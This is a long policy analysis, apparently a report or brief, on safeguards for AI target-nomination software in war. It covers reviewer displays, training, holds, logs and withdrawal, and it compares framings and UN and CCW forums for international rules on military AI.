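A longer explanation can leave a reviewer understanding less, because reading it takes up time needed for thinking. If four reviewers share 1,000 nominations a day, each nomination gets about 115 seconds. Reading ten facts at ten seconds each would leave 15 seconds to think. A screen showing only a score would leave nearly two minutes, but the reviewer would have no information for judging the score.

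For its workshops, the AutoPractices team used a scenario, first written for the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, about a swarm of underwater drones that track and classify objects. It offered participants three designs for the operator's display:

- **Summary only.** The operator sees high-level information and cannot open anything more detailed. This prevents overload, but it also prevents checking.
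- **Summary with detail on request.** Every operator gets the same simple screen and can open all the underlying information. The weakness is that a hurried operator may never open it.
- **Adaptive display.** The software shows more or less detail depending on what it judges the operator needs. This could save the most effort, but the operator then relies on the software to recognise the cases in which the software is wrong.

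Showing detail on request looks like the best default for target nomination. But the age of the data, its source, and anything that counts against the nomination should always be visible, because people won't look for a problem they don't suspect. For the building in Lind's case, a note saying "no training data from areas with ambulance offices" would have been more useful than a page about radio signals.

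AutoPractices also recommends displays that offer several courses of action and show which data points led the software to a target. It warns against designs that nudge the user towards one answer. Several options help only if they really differ, because a choice between three ways to bomb the same building does not prompt the user to ask whether it is the right target.

Analysts and operators should help design the display, and the army can later check the logs to see whether it worked. If reviewers open the underlying evidence in only 2 per cent of cases, the army has in effect chosen a summary-only display. A good display helps people understand a case and decide in time, but a decision to reject a target takes effect only if the reject button actually stops the target from going forward.

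### Training

Training aims to make officers' trust match the system's reliability. Officers may learn to reject good advice if a course dwells on failures, or to approve bad advice if it is designed to promote the system. Even a short description can matter, as it did for the West Point cadets who heard that the AI had undergone extensive testing.

General training in AI is cheap and remains useful when the software changes. But Lind needed to know that the particular system she used confuses ambulance offices with headquarters, and she would learn that best by working through such cases. AutoPractices recommends hands-on exercises with ambiguous cases and failures, including hacked or jammed systems, and continuous practice in cross-checking outputs. Commanders and political leaders also need training because they set the pace and the purpose.

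Armies should update the training when the software changes, and staff should sometimes work without the software, or the skills they need to check it may fade. The training has failed if staff are no better at detecting planted errors after the course than before, or if they confidently describe the software as it behaved in last year's version. The toolkit does not mark any of the seven practices at this stage as helping a decision take effect. Training improves what an officer knows and how she decides, but it cannot give her authority that the organisation withholds.

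Political leaders decide whether to deploy the system in a particular war. They may want to send it quickly because an ally needs help or an enemy has something similar. AutoPractices asks them to weigh the risk of escalation, how the enemy might respond, and whether AI is the right tool at all. It also cautions them about the claim that AI inevitably makes war more precise. A leader who believes this has less reason to ask whether anyone has tested the system for the place where it will be used.

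### Who may approve what, and how fast

Once the system is in use, its control architecture has to specify, among other things, how senior the approving officer must be. A junior officer is usually closer to the evidence and can spend longer on each case. A senior one finds it easier to refuse and sees more of the campaign, but often gets only a summary. If a general has to sign two hundred nominations a day, approval will be little more than a formality. Sending only the riskier cases upwards is a sensible compromise, though staff may come to treat everything below the threshold as settled, as they may with casualty cut-offs.

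The power to refuse a target should extend to more junior people than the power to approve one. If any analyst, lawyer or weapons officer can put a target on hold, and only a few people can lift the hold, several people have a chance to stop a mistake. This will cause some needless delays, and it works only if nobody gets a bad performance report for placing a hold. Warning signs include holds that lapse automatically and rejected targets that return without new evidence. The arrangement supports people's capacity to act with effect, which most other safeguards neglect.

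The time a proper check takes limits how many nominations a headquarters can handle. If its reviewers can properly check 100 a day and the software produces 300, the headquarters can either cut each review to a third of its length or make 200 nominations wait. Shorter reviews let it consider every nomination without delay, but they increase the risk of hitting the wrong building. Waiting protects the quality of the review, but some targets will move away and the evidence on the others will become outdated.

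AutoPractices lists limits on the speed of decisions among its mechanisms of intervention, along with "tactical patience". Such limits give the reviewer time to decide. For fixed targets, waiting should be the default. A separate fast lane can handle immediate threats to troops or civilians, and headquarters should monitor the share of cases that use it. If that share rises from 5 to 60 per cent in a month, the fast lane has become the normal procedure.

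**Cross-checking.** Reviewers could be required to consult independent evidence for every nomination or only for doubtful ones. Checking every nomination catches mistakes even when the software reports high confidence, but it uses scarce drones and analysts. Checking only doubtful cases uses fewer of them, but it relies on reviewers doubting the right nominations. A cell could check every nomination of a person or a home, plus a random tenth of the rest, since random checks can reveal errors that nobody suspected.

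The rules also need to cover cases with no second source. If an unanswered request counts as confirmation, officers will stop getting real checks as soon as they are busy. It is safer to treat a missing answer as a reason to wait or to send the case to a more senior officer. Independent evidence helps the officer understand the case and gives them something to deliberate about.

**Switching off.** AutoPractices includes ways to slow, override or deactivate a system. A single switch for the whole system is simple, but a commander may hesitate to use it in battle if half the headquarters depends on the software. Switching off one function, area or type of target is less disruptive, but someone has to know which part is failing. Either way, staff need to practise switching the system off and using a fallback, because they probably could not switch it off for the first time in combat.

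### Logs

Detailed records help investigators and help the next group of users learn what went wrong, but they take time. In the underwater drone scenario, one option was to document every design choice and operational decision, with sign-offs by responsible people, which would slow development considerably. The other was to let team leaders decide how much detail to record. AutoPractices bases the choice on risk, with stricter documentation for more dangerous uses.

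In targeting, much of the work of keeping records disappears if the system records automatically, as the United States has suggested. A useful log would store what the reviewer saw, the software version, and whether the weapons staff received the decision. The officer would have to write only what a machine can't record, chiefly the reason for approving or refusing. AutoPractices compares such a record to an airliner's black box and suggests that it could be kept in remote storage instead of on a physical device. Remote storage has its own risks, since the enemy would want to read the record.

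Logs mostly help people understand decisions later. They do not prevent a bad attack by themselves, and the toolkit warns that documentation alone doesn't reduce risk. If every entry gives the same reason in the same words, officers are writing to complete the record rather than to explain their decisions. An organisation that punishes people for admitting mistakes will get records like this however good its software is.

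### Review, updates and withdrawal

After a system has been in use for a period, a panel should compare what happened with the purpose and risk limits that planners set at the start. AutoPractices suggests a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts, who then decide whether to continue, update, pause or discontinue the system. It seems worth including both members of the unit that used the system, who know the most but may want to defend their record, and outsiders, who are more independent but may miss how the work was really done. The panel's findings must also reach the developers and trainers, or the next version will repeat the errors. A lesson from one war may not hold in another, so the panel should record where each finding came from.

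It is harder to decide whether an operator should be able to update the swarm during an operation. In the drone scenario, an operator recognises a harmless object that the swarm could not identify. The system could let the operator immediately teach the whole swarm to ignore such objects, or it could let the operator only log the discovery, so that the swarm's behaviour stays the same until the change has been tested. Immediate updates save operators from having to identify the same kind of object fifty times, but they also change error rates during the operation and spread one operator's mistake to every drone.

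An army could let users of a system that nominates targets remove a type of building from the nominations immediately, but require a test before anyone adds one. This would favour civilians when users are wrong, but the army would miss some targets, and an enemy who learned of the rule might try to exploit it. Systems that keep learning in the field need even closer monitoring, because they can change without anyone deciding to change them.

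With weekly updates, retesting everything each time could take longer than the time between updates. It is more workable to require every version to pass a fixed set of difficult cases, including past mistakes such as the ambulance office, and to run a full trial with people after larger changes. If the version number on Lind's screen is newer than the one in the latest test report, the process has failed. Retesting restores people's understanding of the system, since what they learned about the old version may no longer be true.

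Withdrawing a system is easier if planners have decided beforehand what would trigger it, for instance a detection rate below 70 per cent in two successive exercises. Without such a rule, someone can nearly always argue for one more update. A fixed rule can also remove a system that is still better than the alternative, so a senior officer might have the power to keep it in use for a limited time, with written reasons. Arguello recommends planning for secure decommissioning, which includes deciding what happens to the data. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude allowed up to 180 days, which suggests how long it can take to remove software built into a military's systems. An army that can't stop using a system sooner needs another way to work in the meantime. The power to withdraw a system supports the capacity of the institution as a whole to act with effect.

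### The cost in speed

A commander could accept all this and still object that the enemy will not wait. If one side reviews each target for twenty minutes and the other for twenty seconds, the slower side may lose guns, positions and people. Governments take this concern seriously. Goussac and Boulanin report that Britain plans a "digital targeting web" by 2027, meant to cut the time between detecting and striking a target from hours to minutes. Ukraine's digital ministry does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence because it wants rapid innovation, which is understandable for a country under invasion.

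Much of the work, however, happens before time is short. Of the 49 practices that the toolkit assigns to particular stages, only six belong to operational command and tactical use. Setting a purpose and testing a display can delay a system's arrival, which matters in a long war, but they don't slow an attack. They may even speed it up, since an officer who knows where a system is reliable can check those cases faster.

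Buying in small steps can also get software to users sooner. Britain's new procurement model aims to deliver a minimum version quickly and improve it with experience. An army could first use the software only to sort footage, and let it nominate targets only after trials. Goussac and Boulanin think that fast and responsible procurement can support each other if states design for both. They also find that public US documents do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough review, and that the British model does not spell out how the Ministry of Defence's commitments on responsible AI apply.

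Some safeguards do take time during an attack, and it helps to compare that time with the length of the whole process. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes: 20 to collect and process data, 10 to review the nomination, 30 to prepare a weapon and 40 for the aircraft to arrive. Cutting the review to one minute shortens the strike by only 9 per cent. If an armed drone is already overhead and can fire within two minutes of a nomination, the same ten-minute review takes up most of the time between nomination and strike, and the objection is much stronger.

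People who ask for speed often want more targets reviewed each day. An army can do this by adding reviewers, without shortening any review. Good analysts are scarce, but the forty needed to review 1,000 nominations a day are few compared with the force needed to strike that many targets.

The objection is strongest when the targets are incoming missiles or enemy guns that are firing, because even one minute may be too long. People then have to deliberate beforehand, by setting limits on where the system may operate and what it may engage. The objection is weakest when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chooses when to strike, as with the school in Minab.

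Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the safeguards hinder operations in wartime or how many wrong attacks they prevent. A military can measure part of this by running the same exercise with and without a given safeguard and counting the missed targets and uncaught errors each time.

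## Choosing how to describe the problem to other states

A government that has adopted such safeguards may want other armies to adopt them too, either because it worries about civilians in other countries' wars or because it doesn't want to be the only side that spends twenty minutes on each target. Before it can propose anything, it has to tell other states what the problem is. It could point to a kind of weapon, a kind of software, a kind of decision, the way armies develop and use AI in general, or the data the software needs.

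How a state describes the problem, or *frames* it, determines which systems and decisions a policy covers. A ban on autonomous weapons would not affect Major Lind's system, because an officer approves each nomination. A rule on AI decision support would cover it, but might also cover software that orders spare parts. This is why states argue about definitions. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, trace seemingly technical disputes in the CCW expert group to states' interests in how broad or narrow the group's work should be.

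### Autonomous weapons

The weapon framing has the longest history and the most organised support. Its subject, autonomous weapons, is definite enough for a treaty to prohibit some of them. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

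Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations before a UN conference in November 2026, but the conference agreed to something weaker. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Newsday, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

States have also had time to form views on these weapons. When the UN Secretary-General asked for opinions on them in 2024, 73 states replied, but only 31 replied a year later when he asked about other military uses of AI.

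States still disagree about which weapons the expert group's description should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Most states would delete it, partly because it could exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore want the description to cover only weapons that do all three of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and they warn that dropping "identify" could bring in guided missiles. Most others, including New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The wording could matter for a drone that works from a list of targets identified by a program on a distant server. A state could argue that the drone only selects and engages targets, so the narrower description doesn't cover it.

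The main objection to this framing is that a state could fully comply with it while software proposed nearly all its targets and officers approved them in seconds. An example from industry shows how easily this happens. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's national security chief, who defended a company deal on the grounds that it allowed only cloud access. She wrote that this ensured the models "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems". Limiting access to the cloud may keep the models out of drones, but software can rank targets from a data centre.

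Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can answer that a narrow treaty is better than a broad declaration, and that an autonomous weapon has nobody at the end of the process to catch a mistake. These are good reasons to continue the work on weapons, but that work doesn't help people listed by a targeting system like Lavender.

### Technology neutrality

The CCW expert group has mostly taken a *technology-neutral* approach to autonomous weapons. It asks whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, regardless of whether it uses machine learning, simple rules or something else. Blanchard and Bruun trace this approach to the start of the debate, when states were worried about targeted killings by drone. The 2013 UN report that set off the current talks was mainly about robotics and seldom mentioned AI.

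A technology-neutral rule does not go out of date when engineers change methods, and a manufacturer cannot escape it by claiming that a product "isn't really AI".

A technology-neutral rule works less well when the concern is AI itself. Suppose one munition attacks anything that transmits on a certain radar frequency, and another attacks whatever an image classifier has learned to recognise as a radar truck. A neutral rule might require the user to understand how the weapon chooses targets. For the first munition, the user can read the frequency in the manual. For the second, somebody has to ask where the training images came from, what else looks like a radar truck to the classifier, and whether last month's update changed what it recognises. If the text never mentions learned software, nobody has a reason to ask these questions.

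Blanchard and Bruun see another drawback in discussing decision support without addressing the technology. People became concerned about these tools as part of a wider worry about AI and mass data collection. A forum that ignores the technology separates the military tools from that debate and may miss what regulators have learned about AI in healthcare or policing. The UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also keep the two apart, since they deal only with non-military uses.

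Russia uses the word "neutral" to make a different argument. In a working paper for the June 2026 talks in Geneva, the Russian Federation (2026) describes AI technologies as neutral in nature and concludes that states should discuss how armies apply them, not the technologies themselves. Many states that want stricter regulation than Russia also prefer to govern uses. But how an army uses software that has learned from data depends partly on how that software can fail, so a discussion of uses has to include the technology at some point. A text can keep a neutral scope and add specific duties for such software.

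### Decision support tools

Some campaigners want states to address targeting software directly. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. Moyes, who coined "meaningful human control" for the debate on autonomous weapons, now sees the same danger in those weapons and in targeting software, because the law depends on moments when a person makes a morally engaged decision. At the June talks, Privacy International (2026) asked for a similar moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, including decision support.

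Unlike the weapon framing, this framing covers the main systems described in the reports from Gaza and Iran. It excludes autonomous weapons, so a government would need separate rules for those.

The weakness of framing the problem as one of "decision support" is that the category is huge. Armies use such software to manage supplies, forecast conflicts and deliver humanitarian services. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if states brought all of this into the talks on autonomous weapons, the discussion would become superficial or take a long time. Talks on a new agreement covering all decision support would probably have the same problem. The obvious solution is to regulate only the software that nominates targets or assesses attacks.

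Even then, an army can describe its tool as something else, as the IDF does when it calls Lavender a database. States would also have to agree on what AI is. Russia argues that they need a common "basic language" before they discuss restrictions, which could let any state delay restrictions by disputing a definition. A rule could avoid part of this problem by covering any software that proposes targets, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

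### Decisions that people must make

A government can also start by listing the decisions about force that people must make, whatever tools they use, such as approving a target, judging whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and cancelling an attack when the facts change. The same duties would apply to an officer who uses Maven, supervises an air defence battery or works from a paper map.

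States find human agency easiest to discuss when the decision is about nuclear weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants in the June 2026 discussions insisted that people, not machines, must decide on nuclear use. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already applied the same principle to all lethal force in September 2025: "Humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions." One proposal in June was a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people.

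Human agency fits most naturally into discussions of decision support, since it describes what a person needs to make a decision. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that states use the new interest in decision support to work out how to support human agency in targeting. Because flipping a switch can change the category of a system like Patriot, they also suggest looking at when and how people interact with a system, and how the division of tasks shifts during the targeting cycle.

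The IDF and US Central Command already say that their people make the targeting decisions, so a promise that humans will decide could leave their practices unchanged.

States also disagree about what human involvement the law requires. In the expert group in 2025, Austria and Pakistan argued that human control and judgement are implicit requirements of the law of war. The United States regarded them as useful ways to comply with the law, but not as legal requirements. Eleven European states, including France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, argued in a working paper that the kind of human involvement required depends on the context. Russia says that each state sets its own forms of human control, which are "not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". Russia's list of possible methods includes limits on target types, operator training, and control over how factories produce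 the parts. All of these are useful, but an army could adopt several of them and still give its officers only twenty seconds to assess each target.

The framing is therefore weak without the three conditions of understanding, time and effect. It also draws little attention to work that nobody thinks of as a decision about force, such as labelling the training data. And it has to allow people to make some decisions in advance, as they must when defending against incoming missiles.

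### Responsible AI across the life cycle

The Netherlands and South Korea promote a broader description, "responsible AI in the military domain". It covers logistics software as well as targeting, at every stage from design to retirement. The two countries started the REAIM summits and sponsor the main UN resolution on the subject. They deliberately keep the description broad so that companies can take part and states that would never accept a ban may still discuss testing and training.

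India, which co-sponsored the June talks, uses much of the same vocabulary. Its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that states must preserve human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle" and that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Singh also offered India's framework for "trustworthy AI in defence" as a model. Its five principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy.

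This framing covers more of the causes of a bad attack than the others do. It gives duties to everyone who chose the training data for Major Lind's system, bought the system or set its pace. It does not cover autonomous weapons that contain no AI. It also does little to address a policy of accepting fifteen civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter, because a commander can adopt that policy without any software.

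Critics with very different aims object to the word "responsible". Russia complains that the standards for responsible use "fail to clarify who determines, and by what criteria", whether a state meets them, and it suspects that a group of leading countries wants to restrain everyone else. An earlier Russian submission called responsible use a concept "promoted by Western States" that lacks consensus. Guyot and Moyes, who want much stricter rules than Russia does, object that the international discussion has produced a "broadly permissive framework" that could legitimise more automated violence.

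Both have found a weakness, since a state can call almost any programme responsible. The declaration at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026 was somewhat more specific. Its 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). But even a commitment to "robust" training means little unless it specifies what trainees must be able to do afterwards.

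More precise language might not satisfy Russia, whose paper also rejects "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective and non-legal. That objection is weak for traceability, because an inspector can check whether a log records where a nomination came from.

### Data and human rights

Somebody collects phone records, photographs of faces and information about people's movements long before software proposes anyone as a target. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, argue that the official sessions in June treated this data as a neutral technical input. In their view, a state needs a legal basis to collect it, and the collection must be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality here compares an intrusion into someone's privacy with its purpose, whereas in the law of war it compares civilian deaths with military advantage.

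Digital rights groups use this framing because it covers things that the law on attacks does not. A state builds its datasets and buys its software largely in peacetime, when human rights law plainly applies. The framing also covers the companies that supply the data, cloud services and models. In June, Privacy International warned that militaries now draw on all kinds of data, not only traditional military intelligence. Guyot and Moyes go further and argue that people have a right to refuse to let their personal data flow into targeting systems.

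That right would be hard to apply in a war because enemy fighters would also refuse, and an army often collects the data to identify them. A narrower rule would be more practical, such as one that stops companies from handing over data that customers gave them for another purpose.

Governments also dispute how human rights law and the law of war fit together. Most delegations in June accepted that both apply to military AI, but few discussed what human rights law would require. Russia calls it "counterproductive" to bring human rights law into the talks, arguing that these disputes would complicate the analysis of the law of war.

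Joris and colleagues want states to build on existing agreements about civilian AI, but several of these exclude military uses. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence, and the General Assembly's Resolution 78/265 covers only non-military AI. States could still copy the principles but would have to agree to them again for military use.

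The privacy framing also does little to address mistakes that involve no personal data. The school in Minab was on a target list because of an old record about a building, and privacy law would not have corrected that record.

### One system under all five framings

Suppose an army has software that ranks 200 possible targets a day. It finds buildings in satellite images and people through phone records. One officer approves or rejects each target during an eight-hour shift, which leaves her an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds per target. Aircrews then attack the approved targets. Later the army changes a setting so that the software approves the targets itself.

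| Framing | The officer approves each target | The software approves the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Outside, because a person decides on each attack | Inside if the attack also starts without a person; doubtful if aircrews still fire |
| Decision support tools | Inside, if the rule covers target nomination | Doubtful, because the software no longer leaves the decision to a person |
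| Decisions people must make | Inside; the dispute is whether 2 minutes and 24 seconds allow a real decision | Inside, and a breach if people must approve targets |
| Responsible AI across the life cycle | Inside, with duties to test, train and keep records | Inside; the army should assess and test the change, but may then approve it |
| Data and human rights | Inside for the people, mostly outside for the buildings | The same, because the army still collects the same data |

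Most worryingly, the system could escape both the weapon rules and the tool rules just when it becomes more dangerous. Suppose that the aircrews receive only coordinates. The army can say that the system is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot intervenes before the attack, and that it is not decision support either, because the software has chosen the target. The army can then claim that neither set of rules applies, even though nobody has judged whether the building at those coordinates is a clinic. States could close this gap by defining the tool by what it does (proposing or choosing targets) rather than by who decides afterwards.

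"Automatic" can also have a weaker sense, in which the software approves a target unless the officer objects within a minute. The army would then argue that she had decided by staying silent, even if she was on the telephone. Under the decision framing, states would have to settle whether silence can count as approval.

For a government concerned about human agency in targeting, the decision framing is the best one to lead with. It is the only framing under which the change of setting can itself be a breach, whether the attack comes from an aircrew or a drone. The life-cycle framing should supply the supporting duties, because without test results and logs nobody outside the army could tell whether the officer was really deciding. A government that mainly wants to outlaw something soon would do better with the weapon framing, on which other states have already done years of work. Using all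 five framings at once would cover the most but give every state something to object to.

### What the United States, Russia and China say

A better framing is unlikely to change the American position for now, because the United States objects to any UN governance of AI. It led a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023 but has since suspended that work, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Explaining its vote against the Dutch and South Korean resolution in 2025, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

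Russia does not reject dialogue, but it considers restrictions premature and wants any agreement to rest on consensus. It prefers to discuss how existing law applies, so a government could ask it how an officer who has two minutes can verify a target under that law.

China's public language is closer to that of the states that want rules. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the June meeting that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen also called military AI an irreversible trend and emphasised preventing risks. But "weapon systems" may not cover software that only ranks targets. CIGI describes China's position on autonomous weapons as strategically ambiguous. China also wants to keep "lethal" in the expert group's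 description, which would narrow the talks. A diplomat could usefully ask whether China's principle applies to target nomination.

### Civilian protection, escalation and access

Whatever framing a government chooses, other states will make three claims that do not belong to any one of them.

The first is that **AI can protect civilians**. Russia's paper says AI can reduce risks to civilians, improve understanding of the civilian environment and make human error less likely. Several other states told the Secretary-General that they also expect better civilian protection. Guyot and Moyes reply that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" should not outweigh the harm in real wars, where they see more attacks and very little human evaluation.

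Both sides tend to speak of AI as a single technology, although a tool that finds clinics and a tool that finds more targets can have opposite effects on civilians. The claim that AI reduces civilian harm is a serious objection to halting all AI in targeting, but it does not conflict with a rule that people must make targeting decisions, since an officer can consult a map of clinics and still decide. A government can also ask any state that makes this claim which tool it means and how civilian harm changed after its forces began to use it.

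States also warn that **AI raises the risk of escalation**. Many participants in June said that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and that errors could widen a conflict. Suppose one country's software misidentifies a convoy on exercise as missile launchers preparing to fire. If officers have only two minutes to decide, they may strike before anyone calls the other side. The other country's software then ranks targets for retaliation just as quickly, and each government has to respond before it knows that the first strike was a mistake. Russia lists this same speed as a main advantage of AI.

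So far the argument about escalation rests more on this kind of reasoning than on documented events. It may still persuade governments that are unmoved by humanitarian arguments, because escalation endangers their own troops and cities. It works poorly in very unequal wars, where an army whose opponent can barely strike back has little escalation to fear, so the argument gives it little reason to review its targets more slowly. A government that relies on this argument alone may end up with an agreement about nuclear command that does nothing to protect people on target lists.

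Finally, **poorer states want access to AI**. Singh told the June meeting that future rules should ensure "equitable access", "particularly [for] developing countries", and should not stigmatise the technology. Russia makes a similar demand on behalf of the Global South and opposes "discriminatory export control mechanisms". Countries that already have these systems should expect suspicion if they propose limits that would constrain others before they had caught up.

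States in the Global South want different things, however. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among those that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Pakistan argues that the law already requires human control. India wants both human accountability and access, and asks that discussions of autonomous weapons respect "operational realities".

"Access" can mean AI for hospitals and farms, a place in the negotiations, the skills to test what a state buys, or targeting software. A government can support the first three without offering the fourth. Help with testing and purchasing would reduce the dependence on foreign suppliers that Arguello warns about. Arguello's brief includes five governance questions for a state to ask before it signs a contract for military AI. A country that can test a system itself can also more easily refuse one that leaves no decisions to its officers.

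## Choosing a forum

No international forum is specifically responsible for AI decision support in targeting. In 2025 Blanchard and Bruun, researchers at SIPRI, described three options for states that want to address it: add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, open a dedicated process, or take no specific approach and rely on broader agreements about military AI. They thought that states could justify any of these, and that the choice would depend on political appetite. Events in 2026 have made it much harder to add decision support to the weapons talks.

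### Adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons

Using the CCW expert group would save the cost of setting up a new body, and its delegates have spent a decade discussing how people work with complex automated systems in targeting. Some measures that states commonly accept for autonomous weapons, such as clear chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents, would apply almost unchanged to AI-assisted targeting.

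However, the group can discuss only what its mandate allows. Bruun and colleagues report that, for 2024 to 2026, the convention's parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group could also formulate other measures on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems".

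A lawyer could argue that "in the area of" extends beyond the weapons themselves, for instance to software that prepares a target list for an autonomous drone. Major Lind's system would still fall outside the mandate unless it supplied targets to such a drone. Blanchard and Bruun read the mandate more narrowly, as covering systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Since the group decides by consensus, one state that shares their reading could keep decision support off the agenda.

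On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The text was not yet public when the news agency AFP reported the agreement in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is non-binding, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), but diplomats and arms control experts saw it as the most substantial progress in more than a decade of talks. Both outlets say 128 countries agreed to it. The convention has 128 parties, and consensus only requires that none of them objects, so the figure does not show that 128 governments actively support the text.

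The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. On Saturday 21 November, a day later than planned, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, Newsday reported. They have not yet decided whether the accord will be legally binding.

The seven states that had proposed treaty negotiations did not get them, although others also wanted to move faster. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 parties, about a third of the membership, that were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the group's draft. These parties included France, Germany and Pakistan, and their statement left open whether the instrument should be binding. Other states had argued that existing law was enough and that the group should stick to technical exchanges and clarifying how the law applies.

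Campaigners accused Russia, and to a lesser extent the United States, of blocking stronger language in November. According to an AP report in Newsday, both countries want more freedom to develop such weapons. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could also see it as falling short. The mandate's scope depends largely on how the parties interpret the word "elaborate". Diplomats could use it to write a complete draft treaty, but nobody has promised to adopt one.

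None of this gives the group a way to take up decision support. The parties set the 2024–26 mandate at an ordinary annual meeting, so in principle they could widen the new one before 2028. They could also create a separate working group on decision support under the expert group, a possibility Blanchard and Bruun mention. Either step would require consensus, so the states that resisted firmer terms on autonomous weapons would have to agree to discuss a new subject.

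A government that wants a weapons treaty may also prefer not to raise the subject there. The talks have two years left, and a large new topic would take up meeting time, which would help any delegation that wanted the talks to run out of time.

### Opening a dedicated process at the UN

The General Assembly is the most likely place for a new process, because it has already started discussing military AI and no single state can stop it from continuing. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. Earlier discussions took place in groups outside the UN. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

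António Guterres's June 2025 report for the United Nations, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78), summarises states' submissions and is not a text they negotiated. Most states that replied wanted more dialogue to develop a framework for reducing the risks. Bruun and colleagues recount that states identified 11 priorities for this dialogue. One was AI that directly supports combat operations, the closest item on the list to target nomination. Others included data governance, confidence-building between states, and ensuring that private companies comply with international law.

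Guterres recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI as a whole. Blanchard and Bruun had in mind a narrower forum, or part of a forum, that concentrates on decision support. Targeting could still receive little attention in the process Guterres recommended.

The Assembly adopted its second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025. (Klare dates it to 5 December, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and Bruun and colleagues give 1 December.) The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution called a three-day meeting in Geneva, open to every state as well as the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and companies. It also asked UN officials to send a factual summary of the meeting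 to the First Committee.

### What the June 2026 exchanges settled

The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Its agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), scheduled 13 sessions over 18 hours. Decision support shared a 90-minute session on deployment and use with the use of force, accountability, legal compliance and high-risk environments. Speakers also discussed targeting elsewhere in the meeting, and Klare reports that Maven came up. Still, the agenda shows how little time one topic may get when a forum covers subjects from logistics to biology.

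Most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security, and many wanted it to take the form of an *open-ended working group*, which any member state can join. Several wanted the group to focus on specific topics and suggested confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Neither topic would necessarily cover how an officer approves a target, so a government that cares about this would have to get target nomination written into the group's mandate.

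Participants disagreed on what such a process should produce. Klare describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, while China supported a new UN process.

The United States stayed away, having argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Earlier in 2026 it had also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a body open to all member states that makes recommendations by consensus. Because of this dispute, the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Russia nevertheless proposed the commission as the forum for talks on military AI. Just Security suggests that the proposal may have been partly intended to cause trouble, since Russia knew that the United States would probably object.

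South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to use the following months to consider what the General Assembly could do in the autumn. The First Committee could have set up a working group in October 2026, but there is no clear public sign that it did. The timing was awkward because many states wanted to know the expert group's future before committing to a new process, and the Review Conference did not meet until November.

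That reason for waiting no longer applies. The expert group will be busy with autonomous weapons until 2028, so states that want to discuss target nomination gain nothing by waiting for it. If the Assembly has left the question open, supporters have most of a year to draft a mandate before the committee's next regular session in autumn 2027.

### A separate vote on autonomous weapons

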